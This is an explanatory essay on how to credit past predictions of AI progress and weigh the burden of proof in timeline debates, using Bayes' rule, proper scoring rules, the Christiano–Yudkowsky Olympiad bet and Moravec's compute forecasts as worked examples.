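# Credit for Early Predictions of AI Progress and the Burden of Proof in Debates about Timelines

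## The two questions and the terms they use

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, often human level, meaning that it can do nearly all the mental work people do. Forecasts range from a year or two to more than a century, and no experiment available today can settle which is right. People who disagree about timelines therefore often argue about who was right about AI in the past and who has to prove their case now.

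Both arguments have come up among people connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews withdrew a criticism he had made as a journalist in 2015, when he thought the movement was too absorbed in speculation about a technology that did not exist. He now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) "much, much more" than he did then. *The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers to allow at least a 1% chance that superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, arrives within five years. A commenter replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that the person making the claim carries the burden of proof.

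Matthews is writing about credit, or how much weight a source has earned, while the commenter is writing about burden, or how much evidence a claim needs. These are different questions, so they could both be right. A reader might trust Matthews's forecasters but consider human-level AI within five years so improbable to begin with that their forecasts do not make it likely. Another reader might give the forecasters no special trust and still think the claim needs only modest support, because large companies are spending heavily to build such AI.

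Some people deny that credit should count at all. The same commenter wanted readers to evaluate arguments, not the people who make them. Another participant answered that anyone can misjudge an argument, so we should give some weight to the possibility that credible people are right when we disagree with them. This is a good answer, but it does not settle who is credible. A third participant pointed out that many intelligent people have spent years studying UFOs, and that believers in near-term human-level AI are not an expert community in the way that climate scientists are. A record of past predictions is one way to tell such groups apart.

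### Deep learning and scaling

The record in question is mostly about deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are programs with many layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes a result to the next layer. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly one unit affects another. In training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output for an example is from the desired one, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After a great many such steps, the network can recognise images or write text, although nobody has written rules for either task. Scaling means using larger networks, more data and more compute (the amount of calculation), and performance has tended to improve as developers have scaled up.

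The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Scaling hypothesis*, describes a stronger claim that few researchers held for a long time. On this view, intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale, so networks will become ever more intelligent as compute grows. The success of deep learning supports this hypothesis but does not prove it. The sceptical commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* accepts that there has been progress but argues that current language models lack abilities that human-level AI would need, such as assessing what they cannot do and then learning it efficiently. If the commenter is right, a person could have been right about deep learning and still be wrong about the date of human-level AI.

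### What a timeline forecast is

A timeline is a spread of probabilities over years. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo to show how much a single date leaves out. Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, yet gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to arrive by that year. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

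A journalist who reports that Kokotajlo "predicts 2028" is therefore naming a date by which Kokotajlo thinks this AI will probably not have arrived. He gives a 73% probability to 2028 ending without it. If that happens, he will score somewhat worse than forecasters who thought a delay more likely, and somewhat better than those who were surer of an early date. Ord expects many people to judge forecasts more crudely. He fears that once 2027 has passed they will dismiss *AI 2027* and the people behind it, although the scenario was meant as an illustration.

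Ord thinks most people should hold broad timelines, because informed experts disagree and many are themselves unsure. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Even with this wide a range, he puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about one in five, far above what the sceptical commenter would allow.

The labels "short" and "long" have also changed meaning. Ord's essay for Forethought draws on the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant about 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign of human-level AI in the next 30. Many people in the long camp now expect it in 10 or 20 years. A reader who learns that someone "had short timelines" in 2015 therefore learns little about the years that person had in mind, and anyone who wants to give them credit has to find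 the original probabilities.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability, and both credit and the burden of proof can be described with it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky compares the feeling that transformative AI this century is "too wild" to the doubt most people would feel about a founder who announces that her start-up will be the next Google. Very few start-ups become anything like Google, so her claim starts with a low probability, called its prior, and she has to show what sets her company apart.

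Some invented numbers make the calculation concrete. Suppose that one start-up in 1,000 becomes a giant. The prior is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that 60% of future giants double their revenue three years in a row, while only 3% of other start-ups do. If the founder's company has done so, the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if her claim is true than if it is false, is 60 divided by 3, or 20. The rule is a single multiplication:

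posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%, so the founder's claim is still very unlikely despite her strong evidence. A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 20 would raise the probability to about 29%, provided the ratio is still 20 among companies whose revenue has already grown in this way. To reach even odds, she needs a combined ratio of 999. That is one way to express her burden of proof, although the phrase has other senses in argument and in law.

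The same rule determines how much credit forecasters earn. Suppose one investor gave the company a 20% chance of becoming a giant and another gave it 2%. If the company succeeds, an onlooker who trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the first investor by ten to one, because the first gave that outcome ten times the probability. If it fails, the onlooker should favour the second, but only by 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. Scoring rules extend this comparison to many forecasts.

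Credit and the burden of proof both matter when a forecaster's opinion is used as evidence. Suppose someone with a good record announces that human-level AI is near, and she would be five times as likely to announce this if it were true as if it were false. A reader who initially thought the claim 1% likely should move to about 5%, and one who started at 25% should move to about 63%. Both readers give her the same credit, but they reach different conclusions because they started with different probabilities. If her colleagues agree with her but all rely on the same arguments, neither reader should multiply the odds by five again for each colleague.

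Much of the quarrel on the Effective Altruism Forum is over that starting point. The sceptical commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* puts the prior for superintelligence in any single decade at "way less than 1%". An opponent in the thread started from a 25% chance of human-level AI or better within a century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly, and thought even a fifth of that was worth worrying about. In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that people are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones, which is a general reason for a low prior. None of these starting points is evidence about who has forecast well.

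Another participant in the thread objected that a 2% forecast for the coming decade is unfalsifiable. Ten years without human-level AI would be just what someone who had given it a 1-in-50,000 chance expected, yet people who had said 2%, 20% or even 60% could still believe that their numbers had been sound. The odds form shows that this objection is partly right, because such a decade would be weak evidence against a small probability and somewhat stronger evidence against a large one. It would favour the 1-in-50,000 forecaster by only 1.02 to 1 over someone who had said 2%, by 1.25 to 1 over someone who had said 20%, and by 2.5 to 1 over someone who had said 60%. If human-level AI did arrive, the evidence would favour the 2% forecaster over the 1-in-50,000 forecaster by 1,000 to 1.

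### Praise for an idea and weight on a probability

A person can deserve praise for taking an idea seriously before others did, even if their next numerical forecast hasn't earned much weight. Matthews is fairly careful on this point. He writes that the people he dismissed in 2015 disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and still do. They shared an openness to the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. That openness was a good guide to what to work on, but it was not a probability and cannot be scored exactly.

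Some of his other examples do contain numbers. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the report *Situational Awareness*, projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews says the actual amount is on course to be $650–700 billion. Aschenbrenner's projection was too low, but it was closer than those of people who expected no such boom. It is evidence of how well he judges investment, but it bears less directly on when AI will match human experts, which depends on technical questions that cannot be resolved by spending alone.

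Matthews has also changed his mind less than the words "much, much more" suggest. He would once have dismissed outright a prediction that AI will bring economic growth of 30% a year, and he now responds by default with "extreme skepticism". This can still be a large change in the odds. Someone who goes from 1 chance in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has multiplied the odds about a hundredfold but still thinks the prediction is very probably wrong.

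In the forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, readers disagreed about how far the credit should extend. One remarked that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous, superintelligent machines decades ago, so having the idea deserved little credit. Another, who had thought AI a "nothingburger", said that just granting that the AI safety community was right about AI's trajectory was a huge update. A third wanted to extend the same trust to researchers who take AI welfare seriously, that is, the possibility that AI systems have interests of their own that matter morally. This last step goes well beyond the track record, because it extends trust to a different group of people and from claims about what AI systems can do to claims about consciousness and moral status, which improvements in ability do not test.

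Sceptics' errors should be treated with the same care. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a forecaster with long timelines, apparently Ege Erdil, says that some of his predictions were too conservative. He thought AI might take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he expected slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies. On both predictions, anyone who gave the actual outcome a higher probability should get more credit than he does. How much these errors should change his date for the automation of most work is a separate question, because someone can underestimate progress in mathematics and still be right that other abilities will come slowly.

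### Which level of AI the forecast is about

Forecasters can only disagree about a date if they mean the same event. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, and "human-level AI" and "transformative AI" are little better. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Other forecasters set the threshold elsewhere:

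| Whose forecast | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
| Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil in 2023, as reported by Forethought | AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs |
| Kokotajlo's later forecast, as reported by Forethought | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
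| AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023, as reported by Forethought | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Karnofsky | AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology |
| Ord, for Forethought | AI able to take over the world if its goals went wrong, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |

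The choice of threshold can move a forecast date by decades. Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. One person could consistently hold both views, because AI that handles 90% of knowledge work might leave surgery, plumbing and the care of small children to people for a long time afterwards. The 82 years between the dates therefore don't measure disagreement. By a low enough threshold, AGI may already exist. Ord mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that current frontier systems should count as AGI. He sets a somewhat higher threshold himself, but agrees that the matter is open to debate.

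The 2023 comparison of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil avoids this difficulty because all three answered the same question. Their medians differed widely, so the disagreement was real, although Ord notes that their curves overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

Bets also force people who would otherwise argue in general terms to be specific. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan first says he doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon, then calls that description of the disagreement "vague poetry" and turns to the literal wording of a bet that runs to the end of 2044. DeBoer has offered Alexander a bet that the economy will remain basically normal through February 2029. Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's reason for relying on unemployment, GDP and wages, which is that AGI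 is a fuzzy term that lets people move the goalposts. Economic statistics are easier to check, but they don't measure whether AGI has arrived. If an AI system able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs appeared in 2028, before many employers had reorganised their work around it, AGI as Alexander defines it would have arrived and deBoer would still win his bet.

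## How a resolved prediction is turned into credit

We can calculate how much credit a past prediction deserves only if the forecaster attached a probability to a clearly worded question. Many remembered predictions about AI lack the probability. In his July 2025 announcement, reproduced in the discussion thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI recalled that in 2021 he had expected AI to score 30% on a mathematics test called MATH by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic. He was far too pessimistic, but because he gave a single score, with no probabilities for higher or lower ones, we can't calculate how much trust he should lose relative to a colleague who guessed 50%.

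### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. It is useful only if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule proper, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

The most obvious scoring rule can reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives |Y − q| as one possible measure of error, where q is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If she says 100% instead, her expected error is only 0.30, which is a better score.

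Squaring the gap removes the temptation. The result is the Brier score, on which lower is better:

Brier score = (Y − q)²

The same forecaster now expects a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%. In general, someone who believes p and says q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts with showing that forecasters cannot game this score.

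The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and higher is better:

log score = log₂(probability given to what happened)

A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. One who gave the outcome 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 25% scores −2. If two people answered the same question, the difference between their log scores is the credit that one earns over the other, in bits:

credit of A over B = log₂(A's probability for the outcome ÷ B's probability for the outcome)

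The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio, so one bit of credit means A gave the outcome twice the probability B did.

Published scores are not always comparable. Some authors use natural logarithms, and some reverse the sign. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most recent work treats lower scores as better, although an influential 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery assumed the opposite. The version of Brier's rule in *Scoring Rules* adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes/no question. On that scale, always saying 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

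The choice of score matters most for small probabilities, which are common in arguments about timelines. Suppose one person gave an event 1%, another gave it 0.1%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their log scores are −6.64 and −9.97, which differ by about 3.3 bits because the first person gave the event ten times the probability. A person who had said 0% would have no finite log score and, under Bayes' rule, could never regain any trust.

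### The Olympiad bet

Two well-known figures in AI safety, the researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have used bits to keep score. They disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress, and in November 2021 they looked for a question they would answer differently. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to write proofs for three problems. A gold medal goes to roughly the top 8% and usually requires full marks on five of the six problems.

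In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set out the two forecasts. He gave 8% to the proposition that an AI built before the contest would reach gold, under contest conditions, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and after an exchange of emails Christiano treated this as 16% flat. The credit at stake was then:

if an AI won gold: log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

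if no AI won gold: log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

The stakes are lopsided because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, so a failure would have given an observer little evidence about which of them to trust. By his own probabilities, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. He would have needed about twenty independent bets of this kind to expect a gain of one bit. Christiano wrote that such updates are "slow going" and that he would have liked a bigger portfolio of bets.

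He also invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure in advance, which would have raised both Yudkowsky's possible gain and his possible loss. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits from a gold medal and lost 0.44 bits without one.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced Google DeepMind's result, which the contest's own coordinators had graded. A participant in the thread below Christiano's post reported that the prediction market on the bet had resolved to "yes", with Christiano confirming, which meant that Yudkowsky had won his bit.

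He had not made an accurate forecast in any ordinary sense. The table compares both men with someone who knew nothing and said 50%.

| | Christiano (8%) | Yudkowsky (16%) | Saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, given that an AI won gold | −3.64 | −2.64 | −1 |
| Log score, had no AI won gold | −0.12 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Brier score, given that an AI won gold | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, had no AI won gold | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.25 |

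On the actual outcome, both men score far worse than the person who said 50%. Yudkowsky's one-bit advantage means that he was less surprised than Christiano, and a forecaster can earn this kind of relative credit even with a poor score. One participant in the thread estimated 30% and, when asked for reasons, offered little more than an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. If that estimate dates from the same period as the bet, it beats Yudkowsky's by 0.9 bits and Christiano's by 1.9.

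A bad score on one question doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable either. Events that a careful forecaster rates at 8% should happen about one time in twelve. If exactly 8% of them happen, the forecaster's average Brier score on such questions is 0.074, much better than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. It takes many resolved questions to distinguish this forecaster from one who is too sceptical.

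### Weights in a mixture of forecasters

Christiano first explained the bit in terms of a mixture of experts, a weighted average of several people's forecasts. The weights add up to 1 and represent how much the reader trusts each person. When a question resolves, Bayes' rule changes each weight as follows:

new weight = old weight × probability the person gave to the outcome ÷ probability the mixture gave to the outcome

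A reader who trusted the two men equally had a mixture forecast of 12%. After the gold medals, Christiano's weight is 0.5 × 0.08 ÷ 0.12, or one third, and Yudkowsky's is two thirds. If no AI had won gold, the weights would have been 52% for Christiano and 48% for Yudkowsky. By the same rule, a reader who first trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust him twice as much after he lost.

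The change in weights affects the next forecast. Suppose Christiano says 20% and Yudkowsky says 50% on a new question (these figures are invented). The reader who started with equal weights would have answered 35% before the Olympiad result and would answer 40% after it. Doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's moves the average by only five points here, because Christiano's forecast still gets a third of the weight.

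A participant in the thread noted that the same weights result if both men stake their credit in a prediction market by the Kelly rule, which chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of a bettor's money. Another participant worked through the case in play money. Each man starts with 1,000 units and Christiano stakes 333, so a gold medal leaves Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667. The participant used rough odds of nine to one for Yudkowsky's stake and found that Christiano would lead by about 1.08 to 1 if he won. Pricing the bet at the mixture's 12% gives the exact figures. Yudkowsky stakes 45 units, and a Christiano win leaves Christiano with 1,045 and Yudkowsky with 955, a ratio of 1.095 to 1, which equals the likelihood ratio of 0.92 to 0.84.

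### How far the result should change anyone's mind

In his post, Christiano originally told readers who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally to give Yudkowsky twice the weight if Yudkowsky won, or Christiano 1.1 times the weight if Christiano won. A commenter thought these updates were far too strong because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter would have used factors of about 1.05 and 1.005, and would have looked at details such as the year an AI won gold. Another participant pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, whereas readers want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano largely agreed that the doubling was too strong. He moved it to a footnote, where he endorsed the method in general but said it would be reasonable not to update much because neither man had thought carefully about the question.

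Whether the gold medals favour Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1 or by 1.05 to 1 depends on how much of the disagreement came from the two men's general views of AI and how much from guesswork about Olympiad problems. A reader comparing the general views should move both forecasts towards their average of 12%, because the guesswork is not evidence about those views. If half of the disagreement came from the general views, the forecasts to compare are 10% and 14%, and the ratio is 1.4 to 1. If only about 7% of it did, they are 11.7% and 12.3%, and the ratio falls to 1.05 to 1. The commenter's figure therefore implies that almost all of the disagreement came from guesswork. That may be too harsh, but a ratio of 2 to 1 requires that none of it did, which neither man claimed.

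Christiano's later comments support a small update. On the page for Manifold's play-money market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled that his snap judgement had been to rule out a gold medal by 2025. He raised his estimate within a week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without seeing any progress in AI. He put his early pessimism down to a habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and to Yudkowsky's having picked the question on which they differed most. Such a question is more likely than most to expose a mistake by Christiano, so the result is weaker evidence about his other forecasts. He did not blame the whole loss on this, and wrote that public progress in mathematics had come near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

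The amount of credit also depends on which of Christiano's probabilities is scored. Early on, he said less than 4% for the end of 2025, which would have given Yudkowsky at least 2 bits. He also said he would have gone up to 10% if AI developers could attempt the 2025 problems at any time until the end of that year, which would have given Yudkowsky 0.68 bits. The right figure is 8%, because it applies to the terms on which Christiano agreed to be judged, but a small change of wording could have changed the credit by a third or more.

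The result was also evidence about the future of AI, apart from any question of credit. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. He said it might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%, a ratio of about 2.3. These updates would make sense even if Yudkowsky had never made a forecast. Christiano added that they should be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

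Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the single hardest problem in any of the four years. Under his rule for choosing that problem, the hardest in 2025 was problem 6, which neither company's system solved. In 2024 it was problem 3, because that year problem 3 was in combinatorics and problem 6 in algebra. Google's AlphaProof, a system built to write formal proofs, solved problem 6 that year but not problem 3. The 4% forecast therefore scored well, with a Brier score of 0.0016, but it gave Christiano no credit over Yudkowsky, who had not offered a probability of his own.

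Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 medals revealed little about progress. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where hard problems score about 40. The five problems that the AI systems solved were rated from 5 to 25. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other problems had reached since 2000. In May 2025 Google had already announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from a US contest, and AlphaProof's best solution in 2024 was to a problem rated 40. The 2025 contest couldn't test whether the new systems could match those earlier results, because it had no problems between medium and extremely hard. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, since each system got five long proofs right with one submission per problem.

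Before the contest, Epoch AI called medals a "fickle metric" because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do. It also gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly through long brute-force proofs that would show nothing new.

This argument weakens Yudkowsky's claim to the bit less than it might seem. Epoch AI compared the medal winners with systems from the previous year or so, whereas the bet tested what the two men expected in early 2022, before any of those systems existed. An achievement can be unsurprising in July 2025 and still be strong evidence against someone who thought it very unlikely three years earlier. Yudkowsky's 16% also isn't comparable with the Manifold market's 45% shortly before the contest, because the traders had seen three more years of progress.

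A yes/no score on the medal leaves out both the luck in the timing and the details of what Christiano expected. Epoch AI's ratings show how much the timing depended on luck. If one harder problem had replaced an easy one, the same AI systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have gained 0.13 bits instead of losing 1 bit. He had allowed for this kind of luck, since he thought four contests gave AI a fair chance of meeting an unusually easy one. But he had mainly imagined a conventional theorem-proving program winning in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. The actual winners were language models that wrote ordinary proofs and reached a threshold of 35. He had also doubted that a language model could solve hard, unusual problems in combinatorics, and the problem that neither system solved was a hard one in combinatorics.

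Saying in hindsight that a result was obvious earns no credit for predicting it. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one participant wrote that the result "was obviously going to happen" and should surprise nobody who had been paying attention. Another replied that the Manifold market had stood at about 40% just before the news. The first participant then mentioned buying shares in "yes" at about 20%. That purchase is evidence of foresight because it implies that the participant put the probability above about 20% before the outcome was known.

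### Correlated bets

If one bit is so little, the natural remedy is to count many predictions. Their bits add up only if each result is new information once the earlier results are known. Suppose that two forecasters gave these probabilities (invented, except that the figures for gold match the Olympiad bet):

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wins a medal of any colour | 40% | 20% |
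| An AI wins gold | 16% | 8% |

An AI wins gold, so both events have happened, and A gave each of them twice the probability that B did. A earns 1 bit in total. An AI cannot win gold without winning a medal, so the probability of both events together is just the probability of gold, which was 16% for A and 8% for B. Scoring the two events separately would give A 2 bits by counting the same bit twice. Once they knew that an AI had won some medal, both forecasters would have given gold a 40% probability (16 ÷ 40 for A and 8 ÷ 20 for B), so the gold result earns A no further credit over B.

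The general rule follows from the way probabilities multiply:

total credit = credit on the first result + credit on the second result, given the first

Most predictions about AI are linked more loosely than these two. Google and OpenAI reached gold in the same month, with the same score and the same unsolved problem. Suppose one forecaster had given each company a 16% chance of gold and another had given each 8%. The first medal would earn the more confident forecaster log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or 1 bit. Both forecasters would then have thought a second medal likely. If their forecasts for it rose to 95% and 90%, it would add only log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.08 bits. Treating the predictions as independent would give 2 bits instead of the correct 1.08.

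The same mistake is easy to make with a decade of AI news. A person who expected deep learning to improve steadily as developers used more compute may have made successful predictions about image recognition, translation, programming and mathematics. These may all follow from one correct belief, and a scorer who counts each success in full credits that belief several times. Similarly, someone who thought scaling would soon stop helping could lose a dozen bets through that one mistake and be penalized for it each time. Few forecasters publish the conditional probabilities needed for an exact total, but a scorer can still group predictions that share a cause and treat each group as little more than one result. A participant in the thread on the Olympiad bet gave a related reason for a small update, which was that the result was not independent of evidence people already had about the two men.

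### Credit while human-level AI has not arrived

Timelines for human-level AI have not resolved in full, but every year that passes resolves a part of them. Consider two invented forecasters who use the same definition. At the start of 2024, A gave a 30% probability to the arrival of human-level AI by the end of 2026, and B gave 5%. If 2026 ends without it, B gave 95% to what happened and A gave 70%:

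credit of B over A = log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.70) ≈ 0.44 bits

Suppose forecaster A gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date, and forecaster B gave it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, a reader who trusted them equally should give B a weight of 58% and A 42%. If it does, A earns log₂(0.30 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.6 bits, relative to B, and the weights become 86% for A and 14% for B. Non-arrival should therefore lower A's standing much less than arrival would raise it.

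Real forecasts give similar ratios. Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of AI at the level of top experts by 2028. If that AI had not arrived by the end of that year, he would score about 0.38 bits worse than someone who had said 5%.

A scorer who checks the forecasts every year has to avoid counting the same year twice. Suppose A's 30% for arrival by the end of 2026 included 10% for arrival by the end of 2025, and B's 5% included 2%. At the end of 2025, B had earned log₂(0.98 ÷ 0.90), or 0.12 bits. For 2026, the scorer needs the probability each forecaster gave to human-level AI not arriving that year, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2025. That is 0.95 ÷ 0.98 for B, about 97%, and 0.70 ÷ 0.90 for A, about 78%. The second year adds 0.32 bits, which brings the total to 0.44 as before. Adding the full 0.44 to the 0.12 already earned would count 2025 twice.

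A whole timeline can also have a Brier score. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a statistics package, describes the continuous ranked probability score. For a timeline, this score takes the gap at every possible date between the predicted probability that the event has happened by then and the outcome (1 if it has, 0 if it hasn't), and adds up the squares of those gaps. Before human-level AI arrives, a scorer can do this only for dates that have passed. The sum measures how well the timeline has fitted events so far, but good scores on different dates aren't independent successes, because a single late arrival affects the outcome at many dates.

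When the event happens, each forecaster's credit for the whole period depends on the probability they gave to the actual date. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2031, and that in 2024 A had given 10% to that year and B had given 5%. A finishes 1 bit ahead overall, after being 0.44 bits behind at the end of 2026. If A had given 2031 only 4% and B had given it 8%, B would finish 1 bit ahead. A forecaster who expected AI soon can therefore lose credit for several years and still come out ahead. Such a forecaster can also be right that AI would come "early" but lose to someone who spread their probability over later years.

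Assigning credit requires probabilities for particular dates, which a median alone doesn't provide. One person's median for human-level AI may be 2035 and another's 2070, yet both may have given a 5% chance of it arriving by the end of 2026. If it hasn't arrived by then, neither earns more credit than the other.

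## Who foresaw the rise of deep learning

Few of the people credited with foreseeing deep learning attached probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can calculate their credit in bits. Readers can still check which of their statements came true, but "predicting deep learning" can mean at least six things. Some people predicted when computers would match the brain's processing power, or named a year for human-level AI. Others said that neural networks would be the method that worked, that extra compute would matter more than new ideas, or that developers could succeed without understanding the brain. Some also described the kind of system that would result, such as a household robot or a program that answers questions. Most of the forecasters below were right about some of these things and wrong about others.

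### Moravec and the price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began thinking about computing power in the early 1970s, when the computer in his laboratory was far too slow for simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls reaching the opposite conclusion and trying to estimate how much computing the brain does.

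Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the estimate in its later form. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

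In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume, which gave a tenth of this figure. Anders Sandberg, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), thought that even the larger figure might be 10 or 100 times too small. If computing power was doubling every year, as Moravec believed, a hundredfold error would delay the hardware by only about seven years.

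In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec plotted the falling price of computing and extended the line to predict when computers would match the human brain's computing power, which he then estimated at 10 trillion operations per second. He projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The supercomputer came early, in 2004, when Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) also judges the book's hardware projections pretty accurate.

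His dates for the intelligence itself moved a good deal over the years.

| Written | Forecast | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Enough computing power for human-level AI, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | The same power in a supercomputer, given as much effort as went into the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 |
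| 1998 | The brain's computing power in home computers | Before 2030 |
| 1998 | Machines match the hardest human skills | About 2048 |
| 1999 | A freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities | 2040 |

Moravec estimated in 1974 that his goal was ten years away, and in 1999 that it was forty years away. A critic could count this against him, but his forecasts from the 1970s assumed funding that never came, so they did not really fail. Since 1988 his predicted dates have stayed between the late 2020s and the middle of the century.

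Moravec also attributed the field's slow progress to weak hardware. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers had small budgets split among many groups, and their machines stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). If he was right, their programs' disappointing results were poor evidence about what faster computers could do.

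### Did Moravec predict human-level AI by 2010?

Many readers know a different version of this forecast. Yudkowsky (2021) argued that estimates of the brain's computing power cannot be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He opened *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with an invented conversation, set in 1988, in which Moravec predicts strong AI in "2010 or thereabouts". Such a forecast had failed by 2021, which made it a useful example for Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten repeated the date in February 2022.

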